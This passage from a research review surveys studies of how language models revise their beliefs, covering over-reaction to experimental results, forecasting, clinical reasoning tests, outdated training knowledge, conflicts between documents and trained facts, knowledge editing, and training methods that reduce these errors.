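| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer but worse at predicting the rating, possibly because they put too much probability on a single rating when the evidence supported spreading it over several. Comparing their predictions with the correct answer is also a little unfair, because the models saw only each type's average rating for a film, while the correct answer used the full spread of ratings. But when Samanta and colleagues put the type that a model had inferred into the question, some models predicted better, which suggests that they had not been using what they had inferred.

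The same happened when the models judged how urgently patients needed care. The strongest models assigned about 80% probability to the patient's true way of describing symptoms, such as exaggerating or playing them down, but did not reliably adjust their judgments for it. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models misjudged between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases, often calling them emergencies.

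### Over-reaction to experimental results

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model had ten rounds to find the best recipe for a process such as a chemical reaction, choosing from options that included 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst), four solvents and three temperatures. In each round, the model proposed a few experiments and the researchers looked up the results in published data.

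After every round, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability the model assigned to each ingredient being in the best recipe. The researchers also inferred these probabilities from the experiments the model chose, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

The slope was negative for every model and dataset analysed. Akke and colleagues checked this with a measure called excess movement. On average, the sum of the squared changes in a rational reasoner's estimates equals the fall in its uncertainty, so its estimates can swing a lot only if it ends up much surer. The models' squared changes added up to more than the fall in their uncertainty. The swing after the first results was about three times as large as later ones.

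The researchers also found that the slope test is flawed because errors in the judge's ratings can make a rational reasoner look as if it over-reacts. If a model is steadily 60% confident, but the judge rates it at 70% after one round and 60% after the next, the record shows a fall that never happened. Ratings that are too high tend to be followed by falls, and ratings that are too low by rises. In a simulation, a perfect reasoner got a slope of −0.035 when its confidence was rated with realistic errors.

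They corrected for this by replacing the earlier estimate in the calculation with the one from the round before it, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the two ratings that make up the change. The perfect reasoner's slope was then a negligible 0.002, while the models' slopes stayed negative. The flaw doesn't undermine the finding of entrenchment, because if the judge's errors were independent from step to step, they would have made He and colleagues' reported slopes lower than the true ones.

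Both of Akke and colleagues' ways of reading beliefs have a weakness. A model that deliberately varies its experiments, as a good researcher would, may look as if it keeps changing its mind. However, the models varied their experiments very little. They mentioned exploring in about 92% of their written reasoning, yet mostly proposed recipes close to those already in the context. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored more widely when the researchers replaced the table of past results with a statistical program that the models could consult.

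### What could explain the conflict

Akke and colleagues note that earlier studies found entrenchment when models knew a lot about the subject and received no new data, and over-reaction when they knew nothing about it and received weak data. Their own task combined background knowledge with weak data, and they varied the knowledge, in one version replacing the chemistry with meaningless categories such as cars and birds. The models over-reacted in every version, so prior knowledge doesn't explain the difference between the earlier findings. Whether models receive new data is a more likely explanation.

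One possible explanation for both findings is that models give too much weight to whatever has just entered their context. In the entrenchment study, the only new text is the model's own argument, written with its first impression in view, so overweighting it would entrench that impression. In the biochemical study, the new text is a set of results, so overweighting it would make the model over-react. Gemma 3 12B behaved similarly on the latitude questions, where it was overconfident in its own answer when that answer was visible and gave too much weight to advice against it.

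The studies also differ in the models' age and in the form of the question. In one, models answer a question about a single claim, while in the other they divide probability among many ingredients that they may have little basis for ranking. A direct test would give the same models the same questions, with and without new evidence, and use the same judge.

The tasks also differ in whether the model is told how strong the evidence is. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of protein and told models exactly how likely each experimental result was for each class. The five models that answered without extended thinking all ended up giving the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a perfect reasoner running its own experiments did. With extended thinking, Gemma-4-31B matched the perfect reasoner throughout. Most of the remaining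 errors were in arithmetic.

In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed a computer simulation but made up the simulation's output. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and again matched the perfect reasoner.

Models that reason can apply Bayes' rule when the task supplies the numbers. BayesBench's models had no chance to reason, so their errors are weak evidence about current models. The models in the biochemical study did reason, but they still over-reacted when they had to judge for themselves how much weight to give a few noisy results. That judgement is probably harder than applying the rule to given numbers, and most real decisions depend on it.

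### Forecasts when news arrives

Nobody can calculate the right change in an estimate for a real event, so *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) compares models with people. Its test, EvolveCast, uses 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish and revise forecasts. Each question had at least 100 forecasts. For each substantial comment posted, the researchers searched for a related news story from the week before, which gave 1,613 question-story pairs.

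The researchers asked a model for its confidence before and after it read a story, then compared the change with the change in the forecasters' combined estimate. In their example, the story raises the forecasters' estimate by 15 points and the model's by 5, so the model moves in the right direction but not far enough. They didn't score the models against what eventually happened, because a model that jumps to 100% on weak evidence will sometimes be right by luck.

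Yuan and colleagues tested six small models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, three of them trained to reason. The direction of the models' changes (up, down or unchanged) matched the forecasters' 21% to 35% of the time, while random guessing would match 33% of the time. After reading the news story, every model's estimate was further from the forecasters' than before. When the researchers asked directly which way the story should move the forecast, the best model was right 49% of the time. These models could sometimes tell which way the news should move the forecast without changing their own estimates to match.

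Yuan and colleagues describe the models as conservative, but some of their results show the opposite error. When the two larger reasoning models read all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest story, they more often changed their estimates in cases where the forecasters had not changed theirs.

The comparison is also rough:

- Models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so a model that went from 62% to 64% would probably report no change.
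- The formula that converts the forecasters' probabilities caps them at 0.73, while a model's confidence can reach 1, so the sizes of the changes are not strictly comparable.
- The forecasters could follow all the news and watch a deadline approach, while the model usually saw one headline.

Because of these problems and the small size of the models, EvolveCast supports the claim that reading a headline is not enough for a good forecast more strongly than the claim that current models are too cautious.

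### How far a finding should shift a diagnosis

Medical schools have long used script concordance tests, in which doctors rate how much new information changes a judgment, usually on a five-point scale. For example, a doctor reads about a patient with chest pain who might have a blood clot in the lung, then learns that one of the patient's calves is swollen and rates how much more or less likely this makes the clot.

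Experts often disagree about such questions, so answers can earn partial credit. If six of ten experts choose "somewhat more likely", three "no change" and one "much more likely", the usual method gives these answers 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. *Contribution of an Early Internal Medicine Rotation to the Clinical Reasoning Learning* used such a test on first-year residents in France, with an expert panel of 18 doctors who had more than ten years' experience.

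McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten models and compared the scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

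The models revised their estimates too much. They chose the ends of the scale too often and failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing. Models trained to reason were especially prone to strong answers. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored below GPT-4o (58.5% against 63.6%). The summary suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible when a case is uncertain, but o3, also a reasoning model, had the highest score.

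A score of 67.8% measures agreement with a panel, not how often the model is right. A model that correctly identifies whether a finding raises or lowers the likelihood, but chooses the ends of the scale more often than doctors do, will score lower. The lower score may reflect how the model interprets "much more likely" more than how far its estimate moved. The panel's answers are also only a guide to how strong the evidence is.

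A large shift in confidence isn't always a mistake. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had models gather information on simulated patients step by step, and found that those whose confidence moved more, in either direction, tended to improve their diagnoses more.

Models can also diagnose well without judging each finding well. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which o1 outperformed physicians on difficult cases, including real ones from an emergency department, and suggests that such models may help most early on, when information is limited. In a test by the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, however, models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data but struggled at the start of a case. Grok 4 and GPT-5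 scored highest, at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 64%. Neither result shows whether a model changed its estimate by the right amount after each finding.

### Whether a stated probability is a fair measure

These findings all depend on how researchers measure a model's estimate. The simplest way is to ask the model for a number, but the numbers models give are coarse. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that models typically state a confidence between 80 and 100, often in steps of five, and that smaller models do so whether or not they are right. Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer and then reads evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if the answer is correct as if it is wrong. Its confidence should rise to about 91.5%, but if it only uses multiples of five, it will give 90% again and seem to have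 ignored the evidence.

Researchers can instead use the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, but these also depend on how they ask the question. Models are more likely to choose options in some positions in a list, so Samanta and colleagues repeated each question with the options rotated and combined the results. Yuan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the words in the answer, which partly measures how predictable the wording is. In their test, neither this method nor asking the model for a number was clearly closer to the human forecasters than the other.

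Measuring the beliefs a model states can give different results from measuring the beliefs researchers read from inside it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the two in games where players lack some of the information. In the early rounds, changes in the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than changes in their stated beliefs. Over long games, the models' updating got worse.

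Stated probabilities should at least be consistent with one another. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50% could be sold a £1 bet on rain for 60p and a £1 bet on no rain for 50p, and would lose 10p whatever the weather. Filbry and colleagues looked for such sure losses, which philosophers call Dutch books, in the probabilities that three models gave for related future events. They checked whether probabilities that should add up to 100% did so, whether a broader event got at least as high a probability as a narrower one, and whether the same event got the same probability when worded differently.

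When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets of answers failed for almost every combination of model and check. Asking the related questions in one chat reduced the failures to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. A stated probability is therefore a reasonable measure of what a capable model's answers imply within one conversation, where the model can see its earlier numbers. Someone who asks about the same event in a new chat each week, in slightly different words, can't tell whether a change in the number comes from the news or from the wording.

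## When new text contradicts what a model learned in training

A model's first answer in a new chat depends on what it learned in training. If the world has changed since then, a search result or a remark from the user has to override an outdated belief that is stored in the model's weights and appears nowhere in the conversation.

### Why trained knowledge goes out of date

Developers train a model on text collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, and its weights stay fixed after training unless they train it further. *Re-Search* (2026) lists a cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a company changed its chief executive in 2026, neither model can name the new one without newer information.

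*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates answers that were already out of date at a model's training cutoff from answers that became wrong later. Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a cutoff of September 2022, gave Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Shapiro. Wolf was still in office at the cutoff, so better training on the same text could not have prevented this error. Better training could have prevented an error such as naming Wolf's predecessor.

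Errors of the second kind arise because training text spans many years, and a model may learn both an old fact and its replacement. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four small open-weight models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. When the question had no date, every model favoured the earlier holder in slightly more than half of the cases. The researchers then selected the cases in which a model favoured the old name by default but the new one when the question mentioned a date. These made up 4% to 10% of the changes for which the model could readily produce the new name. In these cases, models gave the new name 61% to 81% of the time when the prompt put a date before the question. That rate is partly a result of selecting cases where a date helped, but it shows that a model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer fact.

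A model's knowledge does not reliably match any single date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 facts that change regularly. Some answers were current as of the training cutoff, and others were years older.

### Changed facts, with the new text supplied

*EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared snapshots of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024 and sorted facts about people into three groups. Stable facts stayed the same throughout, changed facts existed at the first date but had a different value by the last, and new facts appeared only after January 2024. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B questions about each group. They scored the answers about changed facts twice, once accepting only the current answer and once accepting outdated answers too. The difference between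 the scores is the share of questions on which the model gave only an outdated answer.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on changed facts, for questions that need a single fact.

| Text supplied | Current answer | Outdated answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 17.7% |
| One sentence containing the current fact | 75.2% | 8.2% |
| 15 passages chosen by a search program | 49.0% | 23.7% |

When given the current fact, Llama-3.1-8B still gave an outdated answer to about 8% of questions, and Mistral-7B did so for 6.4%. With the supporting sentence, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 86.9% of questions about stable facts and 83.5% of questions about new facts. Its accuracy on changed facts was 8 to 12 points lower, and outdated answers account for most of the difference.

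In the last row, the model gave more outdated answers with 15 passages than with no text at all, so it probably picked up many of them from the passages. Inertia from the weights is probably not the main cause. A Wikipedia page about a footballer, for example, usually names former clubs as well as the current one. Models have the same difficulty with a long conversation history that contains old and new facts and doesn't mark which are current.

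### Documents from the wrong date

A document can also be accurate and still be the wrong basis for an answer. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, on dated facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations. In one example, the question is who was president of the United States on 11 July 2007, but the accompanying paragraph describes Donald Trump's election in November 2024. The model has to supply the right answer, George W. Bush, from training. Other examples reverse the mismatch, pairing a question about the end of 2024 with a paragraph about an earlier office-holder.

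| Model | Past date, no text | Past date, text about the present | Present date, no text | Present date, text about the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 57.3% | 70.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.3% | 61.2% | 68.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5% | 26.6% | 54.7% | 38.8% |
| Phi-4 | 47.8% | 10.0% | 51.0% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 10.8% | 53.1% | 42.1% |

In these cases the model should keep its original answer, and the weaker models did very badly. When the text described the present, Phi-4 copied its answer from the text 77.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 3.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. Dates in the text helped GPT-4o, which copied the wrong name 39.6% of the time when the researchers removed them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models are better at spotting text that is too old than text that is too new. Models may favor newer text because users who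 supply it usually want an answer based on it.

Llama-3.1-8B was tested on both EvoWiki and EvolveBench, so its errors are roughly comparable. On EvoWiki, it gave the old fact in 8% of questions when it was shown a sentence containing the new one. On EvolveBench, a paragraph from the wrong date lowered its accuracy by 38 points. Relying on text that didn't apply was the larger problem for this model.

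EvolveBench also includes questions that have no answer because of their dates, such as who was US president in 1712 or will be in 2050. GPT-4o replied "Unknown" to at least 98% of both kinds of question. Llama-3-8B replied "Unknown" to 62.4% of the questions about dates that were too early but only 2.0% of those about the future, so it answered as if its knowledge would still be true decades later.

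### Where more recent models stand

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and for each gave them a one-sentence document with a wrong answer. In one condition, the model saw only the document and the question. In another, the model first gave its own answer, and the user then presented the document as a new source that disagreed with it. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions said that the document might contain errors and that the model should use its own knowledge.

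| Model | Right without the document | Followed the document alone | Followed it after answering first | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

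These models generally follow a document that openly contradicts what they learned in training. Most of them followed it less often after they had already given an answer, much as Gemma 3 12B kept its answers about latitudes when it could see them. They also followed it less often when the fact was well known. After answering first, GPT-5.5 followed the document on 94.6% of the most obscure questions and 71.0% of the most famous ones. This is reasonable, because a model is more likely to be right about famous films.

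The high rates of following the document are less alarming given that the models would have got about half of these questions wrong anyway and that nothing in the prompt suggested the sentence was false. Some sentences were absurd, though, and Llama 4 Maverick did not follow one that named an Assyrian king from around 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

These documents contained false statements rather than updates, and models might treat the two differently. An earlier study, DynamicQA, found that documents changed models' answers less easily on changeable facts than on fixed ones, but another, MULAN, found the opposite. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, ran each study's method on the other's questions. Both methods found changeable facts easier to override on MULAN's questions, but the results on DynamicQA's were mixed. DynamicQA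 had classed facts as changeable if people often edited them on Wikipedia, so it included some that don't change, such as who directed a film. The results on MULAN's better-designed questions therefore suggest that documents override models' answers more easily on facts that can change, as they should. The models were small, with at most 12 billion weights.

Models with a search tool must also choose among documents. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 models on questions about fast-changing facts, including some that other researchers had refined until leading models answered them incorrectly. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%.

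To see why the two best models still failed, the researchers gave them only the documents that contained the answer, and then those documents together with the rest. Most often, a model succeeded with the right documents alone and failed when conflicting ones were present. The main difficulty was therefore conflict between documents and not stubborn memory. (The answer keys had the same trouble with time. Of the errors that Hu and colleagues found in them, 76% arose because the true answer had changed since someone wrote it down.)

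### Expectations about what a speaker means

Training also gives a model expectations about how people talk, and a conversation can contradict those too. If someone says that some places charge a tax, we infer that not all of them do. Linguists call this kind of unstated conclusion an implicature. The speaker can cancel it by adding "I think they all do that now", and we should drop the inference, even though nothing the speaker said earlier was false.

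Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, collected 271 cases in which a remark cancels something the text had implied. Crowdworkers rated how likely the implied statement was with and without the remark. Models judged whether the statement was true, and the researchers checked whether the probability of "true" fell after the remark. On examples from real telephone conversations, it fell in 84% of cases for the best model, Qwen3-32B with extended thinking, and people's ratings fell in 92%. When a fall counted only if the reader had first drawn the implied conclusion, the model scored 40% and people 72%.

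The researchers then removed the conversation and asked the models about the implied statement alone. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted every "not all" statement, so their perfect scores on drawing that inference could come entirely from prior expectation. A model can therefore get credit for revising a conclusion it never took from the text. The check covered only drawing the inference, so it doesn't show that strong expectations make a cancellation harder to notice.

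GPT-5.4 kept its judgement after an irrelevant remark in 96% of the telephone cases, but scored 32% both when a remark cancelled the implied meaning and when one strengthened it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them, but their scoring favours that result. After an irrelevant remark, a model passes if its probability stays on the same side of 50%. After a strengthening remark, it passes only if its probability rises, so a model already at 100% fails. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten sampled answers, so they would often miss small rises.

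### Changing the weights instead

Supplying a document helps only in the conversation that contains it. Developers can also train the new fact into the weights, but ordinary training on newer text does this poorly. Tang, Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B further on up-to-date Wikipedia pages and on questions about them. When the model was asked about facts that had changed, its share of current answers rose only from 7.0% to 10.3%, and its share of outdated answers rose about as much, from 17.7% to 20.9%.

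Some knowledge editing methods find the weights most responsible for a fact and alter them directly. The edited model can usually state the new fact but often can't reason from it. For example, a model edited to reflect that Rishi Sunak became prime minister of the United Kingdom may name him when asked who holds the office, yet fail to say who the prime minister's wife is. This resembles the drowning problem in reverse, because too few related conclusions change along with the edited fact.

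Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that a model should learn a new fact by having to reason with it. Suppose the fact is that Robert Sterling now runs McDonald's. Their method has three steps:

1. Another model, Gemini 3, writes a short background story that explains the change and connects it to familiar things.
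2. The model that is to learn the fact recalls related facts, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that need both, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
3. A copy of the model answers with the story in its context. The model in training learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

In symbols, if *c* is the story, *q* a question and *r* a response, training changes the weights from θ to θ′ so as to minimise

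D( p_θ(*r* | *c*, *q*) ‖ p_θ′(*r* | *q*) )

where D measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. When it reaches zero, the model answers without the story exactly as it would have answered with it.

The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions that depend on the new facts, when it reasoned before answering. The realistic facts are changes such as a new chief executive, with invented people in the roles. The implausible facts include the claim that Japan's official language is Swedish.

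| Method | Realistic facts | Two or three realistic facts combined | Implausible facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights | 3.6% | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| Stories and direct questions, learning answers only | 92.0% | 84.4% | 41.8% |
| Stories and multi-step questions, learning answers only | 94.4% | 99.0% | 43.6% |
| Stories and multi-step questions, learning the written reasoning too | 89.8% | 58.3% | 83.0% |

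Results for AlphaEdit show that a test of recall can be misleading. When Qwen3-32B was edited with AlphaEdit and had to answer immediately, it stated 96.5% of the realistic new facts correctly but got only 4.3% of the questions that depended on them right. When it reasoned first, it recalled only 17.5% of the facts.

The multi-step questions added little for single realistic facts, since direct questions with the same training procedure already reached 92.0%, but they help when a question combines several facts. When the researchers replaced the stories with bare statements, results fell for every method they tried. The copy then wrote, in some of the reasoning the model learned from, that it had to go along with the user's fact even if it conflicted with the real world. Training on such reasoning in effect teaches the model to treat the fact as temporary.

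Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results, scoring 95.8% on combinations of realistic facts. On implausible facts, it scored 84.8% when it answered immediately and 78.3% when it reasoned first.

Qwen3-32B had much more trouble reasoning about implausible facts. After it was trained on answers only, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when it reasoned before answering. In one case it recalled the edit, that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then labelled it fictional and went back to what it had originally learned. In DeReLab, extended thinking made the same model much more likely to give up an outdated conclusion. Here, reasoning restored an old belief because it gave the model a chance to notice that the new one was implausible. This test counts that as an error, but we would want the same behaviour if the claim came from an unreliable website.

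Editing can also damage beliefs that should stay. After training, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions about facts close to the edits fell from 97.0% to 95.4% for realistic edits and from 96.5% to 91.9% for implausible ones. These losses are smaller than AlphaEdit's, but Gao and colleagues also saw the model sometimes apply a new fact where it didn't belong.

### When a model should resist the text

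A model that accepts every document will be up to date whenever the document is right, but anyone who can put a page in its search results can mislead it. In November 2026, *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured both effects. For each of 3,629 questions about dated events, Lai and Huang wrote a true passage and a false one in the same news style. The instructions warned models that the passage might be wrong and told them to give the answer they believed correct.

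| Model | Accepted the false passage, events before cutoff | Accepted the false passage, events after cutoff | Right with the true passage, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% |

For events after the cutoff, the models accepted true and false passages at similar rates. They had little basis for telling them apart, since the passages named no source and the models could answer at most 10% of these questions without a passage. The results for events before the cutoff are a better test of judgement, because the models could often answer those questions correctly on their own. GPT-5.1 could answer 78% of them without a passage, but it still accepted the false passage in 43% of cases.

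Telling a model to put the passage ahead of its own knowledge made it easier to mislead. One prompt did this but also asked the model to check the passage and decline to answer if it seemed unreliable. It raised o4-mini's acceptance of false passages about earlier events from 33.9% to 87.0%. It also cut GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. The prompt told models to check whether the passage was coherent, but well-written false passages are coherent too. Warnings about particular passages don't always help. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still tended to follow false medical evidence after another model had flagged it as implausible or dangerous.

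The success postulate, which requires accepting whatever we are told, is a poor rule for a model that reads web pages, and so is always trusting what it learned in training. A sensible reader would ask whether the fact could have changed since the model's training cutoff. A page from November 2026 that names a new chief executive is easy to believe, but a page from the same date that names a different director for a 2008 film is probably wrong, because no later event could change who directed it. The reader would also consider who published the page and whether it answers the question.

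Choosing the newest page isn't enough. Hu and colleagues give the example of the record for most Album of the Year awards. An outdated page from before February 2024 lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four wins. A 2026 page says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which answers a narrower question. Another 2026 page, from an unreliable source, contains a made-up claim that John Hanes holds the record with six wins.

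## What reduces the errors

A method that reduces inertia can cause over-revision, so we need to measure its effect both on cases where the model should update its conclusion and on cases where it should keep it. Preferably, we would also test the method on a task it wasn't designed for.

### Instructions

Telling the model what to do is the easiest remedy, but it helped only slightly in the withdrawal study by Park and colleagues. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, for five models that had to answer immediately.

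| Instruction | Keep cases | Update cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from the remaining evidence | +3.2 | +1.9 |
| Judge independently of the earlier answer | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Be accurate | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| Check the earlier answer | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| Reconsider | −1.4 | −0.1 |

The best instruction raised accuracy on keep cases most when models chose among three candidates, by 8.6 points. But simply telling models to be accurate raised it by 7.0 points on the same task, so most of the gain may come from any reminder to take care. On FOLIO's logical arguments, the best instruction lowered accuracy on keep cases by 0.8 points, from only 20.6%.

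Xu and colleagues wrote a much more detailed prompt for BeliefTrack. It instructs a model to keep a list of valid evidence, ignore praise and speculation, and check every hypothesis against the whole list. When a correction removes a piece of evidence, the model should reconsider the hypotheses that this evidence had ruled out. This is nearly the procedure a perfect reasoner would follow.

The prompt helped the older Qwen2.5-7B, which failed to keep the right list in the circuit game 48% of the time, down from 99%. But Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, got worse on four of the six measures. Its failures after a correction in the rule game rose from 60% to 69%. The rise could be chance, since it comes from only 100 conversations, but the prompt didn't fix the problem. Perhaps Qwen3.5-9B didn't need to be told the procedure but made mistakes in carrying it out, as when it got the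 host's verdict on an old triple wrong.

### Reasoning first, and newer models

Letting a model write before it answers reduces errors more than telling it to be careful. Writing first raised average accuracy across the four tasks of the withdrawal study, on both keep and update cases, and nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's inertia in DeReLab.

The main evidence against relying on this remedy is that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 declined faster over repeated revisions in *AGM-Bench*. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 kept track of Lee's 1,000 room swaps, so models can avoid this decline when the text states each change and they have space to work.

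Implied changes are harder, and even recent models can fail on them. The table shows the overall STALE scores that Chao and colleagues report for three pairs of models, all released in February or March 2026.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.8% (nano) | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 14.6% (9B) | 31.3% (27B) |
| Gemini 3.1 | 22.4% (Flash-Lite) | 55.2% (Pro) |

GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, scored 8.7%, only seven points below GPT-5.4, but its task was easier because the researchers cut some unrelated conversations to fit its shorter context. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were released a month apart, is more than five times as large. Within each family the larger model scored higher, so size seems to help here, though it didn't in the withdrawal study.

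### Rewarding the right list of hypotheses

Models can also practise revision. In BeliefTrack a program knows which hypotheses the evidence allows after every message, so Xu and colleagues could use reinforcement learning and score each answer automatically:

score = number of hypotheses in both lists / number of hypotheses in either list

In the first turn of the rule game described earlier, the host says that 2-4-9 fits, which leaves three of the four rules possible: ascending, sum over 10, and sum divisible by 3.

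| Model's list | In both lists | In either list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three correct rules | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All four rules | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Ascending; sum over 10 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Only the rule that was ruled out | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model writes eight answers to the same turn, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In some training turns the right list stayed the same, and in others a correction changed it, so a model that always kept its list or always changed it would have lost points.

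After training on the rule game with partial credit, Qwen3.5-9B's average failure rate over both games fell from 65.3% to 18.1%. When the researchers rewarded only perfect lists, it fell to 31.1%.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests why. It studies the choice coding agents often face between retrying a familiar command that has failed and switching to something new. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games played by a perfect Bayesian reasoner, then trained them further with rewards only for success. They could predict which of 400 training runs would start improving by calculating beforehand how many groups of attempts should contain a win for the new action.

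If a model switches in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a switch, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% will. A reward can't strengthen behaviour that never appears, so this kind of training may help least with the models that have the worst inertia. Giving credit for a nearly correct list lets training reward progress before the model has produced a perfect one.

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's failure rates, counting an item as failed if any of three runs went wrong. The rules and faults in the test differed from those used in training.

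| Failure | Before training | Trained on the rule game | Trained on the circuit game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule game: to stay | 47.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Rule game: to update | 60.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Rule game: to ignore noise | 83.7% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Circuit game: to stay | 43.2% | 20.0% | 12.1% |
| Circuit game: to update | 62.7% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| Circuit game: to ignore noise | 95.4% | 34.9% | 16.3% |

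Failures to stay and failures to update both fell, which would not happen if the models had only become more or less willing to change their answers. Xu and colleagues report 24 reductions across two models, averaging 70.9%. The average was 86.5% on the game a model had trained on and 55.2% on the other game. Scores on school maths and general knowledge hardly changed.

Practice also mattered more than model generation. Qwen2.5-7B started far behind, with an average failure rate of 98.0%, and ended at 15.2% after training on the rule game, slightly better than the newer Qwen3.5-9B. (The two models' test items weren't identical.)

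The gains on the other game are less impressive than they look, because both games give the model a fixed list of hypotheses and mark every correction. A model could learn to handle that format without getting better at noticing when a new fact, such as a broken leg, affects an earlier conclusion about someone's commute.

The improvement in ignoring noise should also be interpreted cautiously. The training contained no irrelevant remarks, so the models learned something more general than the items they practised on. But praise, urgency and claims of authority never carry information in BeliefTrack, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much could respond less to legitimate feedback. A test for this would need to include some remarks that should change the answer.

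### Adding the learned direction to an untrained model

Training changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can try to copy that change without altering the model's weights, a technique called steering. Xu and colleagues collected cases that the trained model got right and the untrained one got wrong. For each case, they subtracted the untrained model's activations just before the answer from the trained model's, and averaged the differences. They then added this average to the untrained model's activations as it answered.

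In the rule game, steering cut failures to stay by 78.6%, failures to update by 92.3% and failures to ignore noise by 48.8%. In the circuit game, it cut them by 20.7%, 23.5% and 12.8%, respectively.

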